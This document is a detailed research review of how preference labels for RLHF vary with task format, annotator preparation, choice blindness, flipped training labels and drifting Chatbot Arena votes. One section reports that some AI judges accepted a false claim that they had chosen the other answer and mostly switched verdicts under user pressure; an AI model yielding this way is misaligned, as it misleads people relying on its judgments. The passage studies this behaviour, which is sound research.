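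The researchers responded by testing their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better. Their own reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of those choices, about as often as the ten returning participants repeated their own choices. The restriction gave cleaner labels but reduced the 821 judgments that had passed quality checks to 291. The 72.8% therefore doesn't show how well the model predicts weaker preferences, or whether it can detect when a user has no preference.

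## How the form of a labelling task changes the labels

Repeating a question shows how much answers vary when the task stays the same. Developers also have to decide whether people score answers or compare them, how many questions appear on each screen, and what training annotators get first. In several experiments, researchers changed one of these choices and kept the material fixed.

### Scoring answers and choosing between them

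*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two formats for judging the same chatbot answers. Some people rated single answers from 1 to 7. Others saw two answers to the same prompt and either chose one or called them equal. The researchers treated the answer with the higher rating as the preferred one. On 500 pairs of answers, the two formats gave the same result 40.6% of the time.

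Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45.0% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, and in 14.2% the two formats produced opposite preferences. Different people did the rating and the comparing, 13 in each group, so the mismatches don't mean that people contradicted themselves.

Another figure in the paper suggests that much of this mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. Within the comparison format, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's choice against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the two formats agree 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% of the time. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as asking one more person in the same format. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since each format's result combined three people's judgments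 and should be steadier than one person's choice. The change of format may well have added some disagreement, but the 59% mismatch rate is poor evidence of how much.

The format of a labelling task could affect the labels. Suppose a user asks for three tips on sleeping better, in one sentence each. Answer A gives three familiar one-line tips. Answer B gives three detailed paragraphs of specific advice. An annotator thinks that A deserves 6 for following the instructions and 4 for useful detail, and that B deserves 3 and 6 respectively.

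When the labeller sees one answer at a time, she mostly checks it against the request, so following instructions counts twice as much as detail. When she sees both answers together, A seems to lack detail compared with B, and the weighting reverses.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rated alone | (2 × 6 + 4)/3 = 5.3 | (2 × 3 + 6)/3 = 4.0 |
| Compared side by side | (6 + 2 × 4)/3 = 4.7 | (3 + 2 × 6)/3 = 5.0 |

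A labeller may rate response A higher than response B, yet choose B when asked to pick between them. She might repeat both judgments next week, like a student who kept choosing a safe bet over a long shot while putting a higher price on the long shot.

Bansal and colleagues describe a real case much like this one. People who compared two answers preferred the dense one because the other was dull, while people who rated the answers marked the dense one down for its density and for straying from the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, where dense answers get higher ratings and accurate ones win comparisons, so whether rating or comparing favours dense answers probably depends on the item.

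The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers written by a small language model. People judged these picks, and answers chosen at random, against an older OpenAI model's answers to 553 prompts. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate.

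| How people judged the final answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| By comparing | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Each system came out ahead under the format it was trained on. The 0.7-point lead in the second row amounts to about four prompts, so it is weak evidence that the ranking reversed. But a 5.9-point lead under one format disappeared under the other, and a developer who had run only the comparisons would have thought that one system brought twice the improvement of the other.

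Whether rating or comparison is closer to what the developer wants depends on how people use the system. Most chatbot users see only one answer, which is an argument for rating. Comparison is closer to the situation of someone choosing between two products.

### One set of tweets, five versions of the task

Arranging the same two questions differently across screens can also change the labels. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and a tweet could receive either label, both or neither. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task.

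| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

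Across the versions of the task, the share of offensive labels varied by 7.4 percentage points and the share of hate speech labels by 6.7. People used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this design is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Perhaps people who had ticked one box felt they had dealt with the tweet. In the last two versions, each label was less common when it came second. Fatigue could explain this, since by then people had already gone through up to 50 tweets once.

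To see whether the differences carried over to AI systems, Kern and colleagues trained separate copies of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each version and tested every copy on labels from all five. For offensive language, the copies trained on one-screen labels had an average accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, the averages ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Copies did no better on test labels from their own version, though they might have if each version's labels had reflected a different idea of hate speech.

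The trained models' predictions also agreed with one another more than the labels did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the majority hate speech labels from any two versions agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, while the models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Different people had labelled each version, so part of the low agreement between labels was ordinary disagreement between people. Training on thousands of labels seems to have smoothed out much of that disagreement, and the version of the task had a modest effect on the models.

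Differences in labels between versions of the task are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know how much hate speech there is. Kern and colleagues suggest that either every tweet has one true label and the differences are errors, or the versions are equally valid and models trained on different versions learn slightly different concepts. We can't tell from the data which reading is right.

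### Training people to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to use such effects, which researchers usually treat as a nuisance. Every RLHF method assumes a preference model, a rule by which people turn what they want into choices. When people follow a different rule, the method infers the wrong preferences from their answers. The researchers changed the task so that people would follow the rule the method already assumed, rather than looking, as is usual, for a rule that describes people better.

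Participants in the study watched a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move cost one point, a coin earned one point, and reaching the destination earned 50. Participants learned these values and then judged pairs of short paths. The researchers compared two main rules for how people make these judgments. Under the first, which most RLHF methods assume, people prefer the path that collects more points. Under the second, they prefer the path with less regret, which is the number of points lost through poor decisions.

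The rules can give different answers. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination, and the best plan is to drive straight there, which scores 50 − 10 = 40 points. Both paths below last three moves.

| | Points on the path | Moves still needed | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drives away and collects two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | 13 | −1 + 50 − 13 = 36 | 4 |
| Drives towards the destination | −3 | 7 | −3 + 50 − 7 = 40 | 0 |

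Both rules use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn a difference in scores into a probability. People should choose the coins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, under the points rule, and the direct route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%, under the regret rule. If people follow the regret rule but the algorithm is built on the points rule, it may infer that people dislike coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering how people choose between paths. Showing people each path's points or regret moved them towards choosing by that quantity, in an experiment with about 40 people per group. This isn't practical outside a game, because it requires knowing the values that RLHF is supposed to discover. Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, but when they moved to a new game with different point values, only the points training still had an effect.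 The researchers blame fatigue, though untrained people were already close to the regret rule, which left less room for training to change their choices.

The third method changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards the points rule. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards the regret rule, but this shift could have been due to chance. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage a third rule, based on how good a position the vehicle ends up in. Instead, it moved people significantly towards the regret rule. The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results.

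Steering usually helped the algorithm recover the true point values, but it clearly failed with the points rule. People trained on that rule followed it closely, yet an algorithm that assumed the same rule learned less accurate values from their choices than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the rule itself, because choices that follow it can leave the underlying values unclear.

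### Better measurement or manufactured agreement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't try to change what people want, only how people express it. That is believable in the game, where a participant could reasonably take "Which path do you prefer?" to be about points or about driving skill. A more specific question removes this ambiguity, and the researchers can check the result because they set the point values themselves.

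Chatbot answers come with no such values. Suppose a developer trains annotators to count "helpful" as "informative", as in the earlier example of the user whose dog has died. Agreement will rise and the labels will fit the reward model better, whether or not grieving users want information. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives an extreme case of the same trade-off. Anyone can reproduce a keyword count, but it usually misses much of the concept the researcher cares about.

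Whether it is legitimate to train on annotators' labels depends partly on why the developer asks for them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

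Annotators who apply a company's content policy are extending the designers' judgment, so it makes sense to train them and test them against the designers' own labels. Agreement is also a good sign when annotators are reporting facts. But Coyne argues that high agreement is the wrong goal when annotators are supposed to show what the public thinks or decide on its behalf, because the public disagrees. Training them to agree would remove the differences the developer wanted to record. A company can't train annotators to apply its policy and then describe their labels as "human values".

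Preparation doesn't always make annotators agree more. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 60 of 104 annotators talked to an AI interviewer about their own experience before labelling ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. They rated the posts' harm at 3.12 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the other annotators, and agreed with one another less. The conversation may have reminded them of relevant things they knew. It may also have led them to think the researchers expected them to find harm.

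Munir and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think the lower agreement counts against it. That evidence isn't decisive, because a hint that influenced some people more than others would also spread the ratings out. A change in agreement, whether up or down, doesn't prove that a measurement has improved or become more authentic. A developer needs a check that is independent of the preparation, such as whether users who never saw the guidelines got what they needed.

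Outsiders can rarely make this check. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a form of survey design, read OpenAI's public reports on alignment since 2017 and concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for others to evaluate whose values the systems reflect.

### Order from comparisons, scale from ratings

For some material, comparisons seem to produce steadier judgments than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge the same 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. The paintings fell into three categories, and five experts judged each category. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared pairs of paintings on each quality, with ties allowed.

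Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how well the experts' rankings matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. One reason could be that experts use the rating scale differently, so that a strict expert gives a 3 to a painting that a generous expert would give a 4. The number of judgments could also contribute, since an expert rated each painting once per quality but saw it in about 24 comparisons. The researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments.

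Comparisons show which of two items is better, but not how good either one is. The Bradley–Terry model, which converts comparisons into scores, uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. Comparing fifty mediocre paintings with each other could therefore produce the same scores as comparing fifty masterpieces with each other. Similarly, a reward model trained only on comparisons may learn which of two answers is less harmful without learning whether either is acceptable.

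Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings. They picked out paintings on whose ratings the experts closely agreed and used them as anchors. The anchors influenced the comparison scores and also fixed a and b in the formula that converts a comparison score q to the 1–5 scale:

$$\text{final score} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

If a is 1 and b is 0, a painting with q = 0 scores 3.0 and one with q = 1 scores 3.9. Raising b to 1 raises these scores to 3.9 and 4.5 without changing the paintings' order. Two statistical methods for turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without them. This shows that the anchors fix the scale, but not that the experts put it in the right place, because both methods used the same anchors.

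*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI judges are more easily swayed by style when they compare answers than when they score them separately. The researchers rewrote answers that a judge had rejected so that they sounded more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges, four open-weight models, changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared answers and in 9% when they scored them separately. When two answers followed every formatting instruction equally well, the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons but gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored the answers separately.

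When answers are shown side by side, any visible difference can decide the outcome, including one that shouldn't matter. The low figure for separate scores isn't entirely good, because a judge that gives most answers the same score will also miss real differences. Tripathi and colleagues tested only models, so their percentages don't apply to people. But their results are a reason not to treat the painting experts' higher agreement as proof of better judgment, since people can also agree because they all noticed the same superficial feature.

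### Whether AI annotators escape these effects

AI models now do much of the labelling that people used to do, and they don't tire after 50 tweets. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 3,000 tweets in 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model gave both labels at once and in which order, whether it saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled the tweets three times in every version.

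When the version stayed the same, each model's labels agreed closely from run to run, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between versions, the median fell to 0.76, even though the researchers first took the majority of each model's three answers, which removes some random variation. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and version. A developer who tested an AI annotator only by rerunning the same version would have found it very reliable and missed the differences between versions.

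The models' labels also varied more with the form of the task than people's had. Reiter and colleagues compared the standard deviation of label rates across versions of the task, excluding versions that asked for confidence because Kern and colleagues had never asked people for it. For offensive language, the standard deviation was 4.6 points for models and 3.3 for people, and for hate speech it was 5.1 and 2.7. The comparison is rough because the versions differed, and people never had to label six tweets at once. The study also did not test Claude or Gemini, and it included small, older models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

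Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence doesn't measure how stable its labels are across versions of the task. Asking models for their confidence raised the share of offensive labels by 2.3 points, and grouping tweets lowered the stated confidence by 6.6 points on average. Their other figures are somewhat more favourable. On average, stated confidence was within 5 or 6 points of the rate at which labels stayed the same across versions, compared with 16 to 22 points for the rate at which they matched an individual person's label. But these averages don't show that confidence identifies which labels will change.

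Nakamura and colleagues are more optimistic about AI annotators. Three human coders (the researchers themselves) and 13 models used the same written rules to sort texts from 14 political science studies. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts the humans had also disagreed about, and clarifying a vague rule raised agreement for both humans and models. The researchers conclude that the human label shouldn't automatically be preferred when a person and a model disagree.

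The two studies are compatible. Nakamura and colleagues gave people and models the same instructions, but agreement under one set of instructions doesn't show that both would react the same way to a new layout. On the tweets, asking for both labels together lowered the share that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7. If a person and a model had flagged the same number of tweets when each label had its own question, combining the questions would create a gap of about 8.7 points. The model would then look too strict, even though the tweets and definitions hadn't changed.

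## Annotators who did not notice that their choice had been swapped

Researchers can also test a judgment by showing people an answer they didn't give, as if it were theirs, and seeing whether they object. Many don't, and some even explain why they chose it. Psychologists call this choice blindness. A 2026 experiment found it in people comparing chatbot answers. People can miss a swap for reasons other than lacking a real preference, so this finding doesn't necessarily mean that annotators have none.

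### Swapped photographs and reversed opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and at most 26% when later reports are included. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones.

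Some people gave reasons that mentioned features only the face they had not chosen had. Other reasons could only have been about the face they had chosen. For example, someone praised the smile of the woman in the photograph they were holding, though she looked solemn.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tried something similar with opinions. In a park, 160 people rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. Participants noticed 47% of the reversals, either at the time or in a later interview. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their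 original view at least once.

People with stronger opinions were more likely to notice a reversal, but even when they had marked 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed 31.4% of the reversals. Some of the misses on milder answers may not be contradictions, since the earlier research on "forbid" and "allow" suggests that a person can disagree with both versions of the surveillance statement. That explanation is less plausible for answers of 1 or 9.

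### The same trick with chatbot answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) built swaps into a typical labelling task. Fifty paid participants each read 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preference labels, and chose the better answer in each pair. After half of these choices, participants saw a new page with one answer, labelled as the one they had chosen, and were asked to explain why. For each participant, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

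One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer explaining that people had come to associate the planet Venus, which shines brightly in the morning, with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate for saying that Lucifer was the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

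That participant had evidently read the swapped answer and accepted it as their own choice. Most of the justifications were different:

| What the justification drew on | Swaps | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Objected that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models did most of the sorting, so the boundaries between categories are approximate. Of the 111 undetected cases where the justification matched one of the two answers, 62% matched the original choice. Wu treats these cases as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that the participants remembered their choice and missed the swap because they started typing without reading the page.

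### What a missed swap shows

Wu's software recorded each choice before it displayed the wrong answer, so a missed swap didn't change a label. Wu says that people who notice a swap without objecting "produce the same corrupted training signal", but that would be true only if the platform had stored the wrong answer.

Such mistakes do happen. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that nobody found for months. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. The experiment is good evidence that asking annotators to explain their recorded choices would catch few errors of this kind, but much weaker evidence about whether the original choices were sound.

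People may miss a swap because they have forgotten what they chose. *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task* (Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson, 2015) tested 37 people's memory about 15 minutes after they had made a series of choices between faces. Participants recognized faces from swapped pairs about equally well whether they had missed the swap (89.1%) or noticed it (92.5%), so they had evidently looked at the faces properly. But when asked whether they had originally chosen the face, they were right only 43.6% of the time after a missed swap, compared with 72.6% after a noticed one. Poor memory could have caused them to miss the swap, or the swap could have distorted their memory.

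People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer-based experiments with 64 people. Participants mentioned more than half of the swaps at the time, and afterwards correctly picked out 65.5% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils also widened at unmentioned swaps, a sign of surprise. Some participants thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

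Participants later identified 83% of the unmentioned swaps between colour photographs of varied subjects, but only 29% of those between faces. Some may have worked out which pairs were swapped only when they saw them again. The results therefore show that silence is a poor measure of what people notice, but not that people notice most swaps without saying so. In Wu's experiment, nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu recruited only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, who may have been reluctant to dispute what the website showed them.

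The way people can object may also affect how often they report a swap. Pärnamets and colleagues provided a button for saying "I actually prefer the other face", and participants used it on 62.8% of swaps. Wu's participants had to raise the problem themselves in a written justification. Faces and chatbot answers are too different to compare directly, but people also chose "no opinion" and equal treatment more often when researchers offered those options.

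Finally, people may not care much which answer they chose. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when chance would give about 50%. Many of the pairs may have been close, or some participants may not have read them carefully. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to mention a swap when they had been confident in their choice.

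### Asking again after the swap

Showing people both answers again later and asking which is better could distinguish these explanations. The retest should include pairs that were never swapped, because an earlier three-day retest found that people often change their choices between chatbot answers anyway.

| Explanation for the missed swap | Second choice on unswapped pairs | Second choice on swapped pairs |
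|---|---|---|
| Firm preference, but forgot or kept quiet | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| Weak or no preference | Often different | Different about as often |
| Swap changed the preference | Usually the same | Shifts towards the swapped answer |

This wouldn't show whether participants forgot their choice or noticed the swap and didn't mention it. To find out, researchers could tell participants that the website may have made mistakes and ask which answer they remember choosing. Wu leaves retesting to future work, but earlier studies have retested people's choices of faces and their political opinions.

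In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had 40 people choose between the same faces twice in one session. People repeated 93.3% of their choices when there had been no swap, 56.6% after a swap, and only 43.8% after a swap they hadn't noticed. The swaps seem to have changed what people preferred, because weak preferences alone would also have made them inconsistent when there was no swap.

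Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that participants had rated the supposedly chosen face first, straight after each swap, which could have influenced their later judgments. However, Johansson and colleagues had also run a version without ratings, in which a swap lowered consistency from 83.3% to 61.6%, a smaller but still substantial drop. When people looked at the rejected face for ten seconds without any deception, they repeated 78.3% of their choices, so the extra viewing time doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

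Taya and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the change can be temporary. About six minutes after making their choices, participants rated each face separately. On average, they rated the face they had chosen above the one they had rejected by 0.91 standard deviations when the faces had not been swapped and by 0.38 when they had. When 25 of the 32 participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the differences were 0.58 and 0.55, so the effect of the swap had disappeared.

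With political opinions, the effect can last at least a week. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly moved some of the participants' survey answers to the opposite side of the scale. In the first experiment, participants corrected about half of these changes. Their opinions were still shifted a week later, considerably more so among those who had been asked to give reasons for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings.

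Giving reasons may therefore help make a false choice persuasive. Wu asked for written reasons after every swap, but in standard preference labelling people usually click on an answer and move on, so they have fewer chances to talk themselves into a preference this way.

### AI judges told they had chosen the other answer

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The models had an advantage over people because their original choice and reasoning were still in the conversation.

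In another version, the models first gave only their choice, without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. The paper's abstract highlights this increase, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still rejected the claim almost every time. Wu concludes that some models only compare the claim with their earlier reasoning, while others go back to the two answers.

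Forgetting can't explain the result, because the model's original choice was still visible. A model might instead have taken the question as a request to argue for the other answer. Models switched much more often under open pressure. When a user correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, saying the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

These figures are weak evidence about the labels that AI judges normally produce, because a judge usually gives its verdict in one reply and nobody misreports it afterwards. They are more relevant when a model must later review or defend its verdict. The models Wu tested included small and older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the rates may not apply to current models.

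### Reward models trained on flipped labels

To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu randomly flipped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models on them, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Accuracy was the share of test pairs on which the model gave the human-preferred answer the higher score, and the reward margin was the average difference between the two scores.

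Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, while it took flipping about 33% to halve the larger model's. Accuracy changed much less. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry model helps explain the difference. If people prefer answer A with probability P and a share s of the labels are flipped at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

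$$P' = (1-s)P + s(1-P) = \frac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(P-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose answer A leads by a margin of 1, so that it wins 73% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces its share to 64% and its margin by 43%, to 0.57. A is still ahead, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. With enough data, random flips don't change the order as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels.

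Wu presents the steady accuracy as a sign that the standard check misses corruption. That is partly true, but the steady accuracy also shows that reward models can tolerate random errors fairly well. Margins should shrink when labels disagree more. Under the formula, a margin of 1 would halve with about 23% of labels flipped, which is between Wu's two results.

Flipped labels also made the reward models worse at selecting answers. Wu had them choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The improvement over choosing at random shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared when half were flipped. Each model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the choices were getting better. But this test measures agreement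 with another reward model, and people might have judged the answers differently.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins in one test and the 30% with the largest in another. Flipping the small-margin pairs reduced the reward margin almost to zero and reversed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after flipping the large-margin pairs.

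Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns more from close pairs. During training, a pair changes the model in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives to the labelled choice. For a correctly labelled pair, P is about 95% with a margin of 3 and about 55% with a margin of 0.2, so the closer pair has about nine times as much influence (0.45 compared with 0.05). Once a model gets the clear pairs right, it learns finer distinctions mostly from the close ones, so flipping the labels on close pairs teaches it those distinctions backwards.

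That can't be the whole explanation, because a flipped label on a clear pair initially pushes the model harder in the wrong direction (0.95) than one on a close pair (0.55). Perhaps training on the remaining clear pairs corrects the error. Obvious faults, such as not answering the question, probably appear in many pairs, while any particular subtle distinction appears in fewer.

The result is relevant to unstable preferences because people waver most on close pairs. But Wu flipped every label in the closest 30% of pairs, while annotators who chose at random on those pairs would reverse only about half of the labels, or 15% of the dataset.

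## Chatbot Arena votes on models that did not change

Arena's votes are a far larger retest than any of the experiments so far. Visitors and prompts change constantly, but many models have fixed versions, so visitors can compare the same two models thousands of times over several months. If the verdicts on such a pair change, the likely causes are the voters, their prompts or the website.

### From votes to a ranking

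Arena chooses which two models a visitor compares in a blind battle. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it usually draws public models with equal probability and lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead about 51%.

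Arena also anchors its scale by giving one model a fixed score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena gave the open model Mixtral 8x7B a score of 1,114, and that it counts a tie as one win and one loss for each model.

Some votes now come from a different task, ordinary one-model chats that Arena turns into battles. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has converted 10% of these chats since March 2026 and counted the resulting votes since May. It counts only votes for one of the two answers, not ties. Arena found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It added a term to the ranking formula to correct for each effect.

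### Harsher verdicts on the same models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu, in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of fixed models. The models were either dated versions that companies offer as unchanging or models with published weights. Comparing each pair with itself over time, they found that the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

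Choices between the two answers were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the decisive votes, with no trend. Within the margin of error, its share could have risen or fallen by about 1.9 points. Over the same months, rejections of both answers became about 14 points more common. In the early months of the 2023 record, when there were few votes on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, so the evidence for stable comparisons applies only to 2024.

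Chen and colleagues explain the difference with an acceptance threshold, the lowest quality that a visitor will accept. If the visitor thinks the answers have quality $q_A$ and $q_B$, and the threshold is $r$, then

$$\text{the visitor votes "both are bad" if } \max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise prefers the better answer. Suppose A is worth 6 and B is worth 5. A visitor with a threshold of 4 votes for A, and one with a threshold of 7 rejects both, though A is still better. Closer reading can have the same effect. A visitor with a threshold of 5.5 who spots a mistake in each answer, and so marks them down to 5 and 4, also rejects both. The votes can't distinguish higher standards from closer reading, and Chen and colleagues call both "pickier".

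The threshold alone doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Suppose 100 votes include 60 for A, 30 for B and 10 for "both are bad", and stricter visitors then reject both answers in 15 more cases. If 10 of those votes would have gone to A and 5 to B, A keeps two-thirds of the decisive votes. If all 15 would have gone to B, A's share rises to 80%. The flat share in 2024 is therefore a separate finding. It fits the older idea that people's remembered standards drift, but that they can compare two things in front of them without relying on those standards.

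Stricter voters can still shrink the gaps in a ranking that counts "both are bad" as a tie, as Chen and colleagues' own ratings do. If 64% of votes are decisive and the stronger model wins two-thirds of them, with every other vote counted as half a win, its average result is 0.64 × 2/3 + 0.36 × 1/2, or 0.607. This gives it a lead of about 75 points. If 14 of every 100 votes then change from decisive to "both are bad", the order of the models stays the same, but the stronger model's average falls to 0.583 and its lead to about 58 points.

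Across the whole site, the models improved, but voters' standards also rose, so "both are bad" votes did not become less common. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

### Prompts, software and a changing crowd

Visitors may have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. The log contains no text, but it records each prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels related to difficulty. Adjusting for these and for conversation length lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. On easy, single-message English prompts, the trend is 1.30. Prompts that many people had sent would be a better test. Their trend is 1.61, but they have so few votes that the true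 figure could be zero. People who have learned where chatbots fail could write harder questions that get the same labels, so harder prompts may explain part of the rise, but the trend on easy prompts makes it unlikely that they explain all of it.

A company can also run a fixed model with different hidden instructions or a lower limit on length. Chen and colleagues therefore looked separately at models whose answers had stayed about the same length, and found a rise of 1.16 points a month. To test whether website changes explained the rise, they reviewed 56 changes to the voting page's code and measured the trend only within the periods between changes, finding a rise of 1.03 points a month.

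The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis, but it ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, so its direction is fairly certain and its size much less so. Few pairs lasted the whole period, and half of the votes came from pairs with records of about two months or less, so the long-run rise is estimated by combining many overlapping pairs.

The same voter identifiers chose "both are bad" more often over time, so the increase probably did not come only from stricter people joining. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 identifiers for at least a month each and found that "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. The rise was 2.30 points when they compared the same identifier's votes on the same pair, though this rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were also stricter, with the chance that an identifier's first vote was "both are bad" rising by 1.25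 points for each month later that it first appeared.

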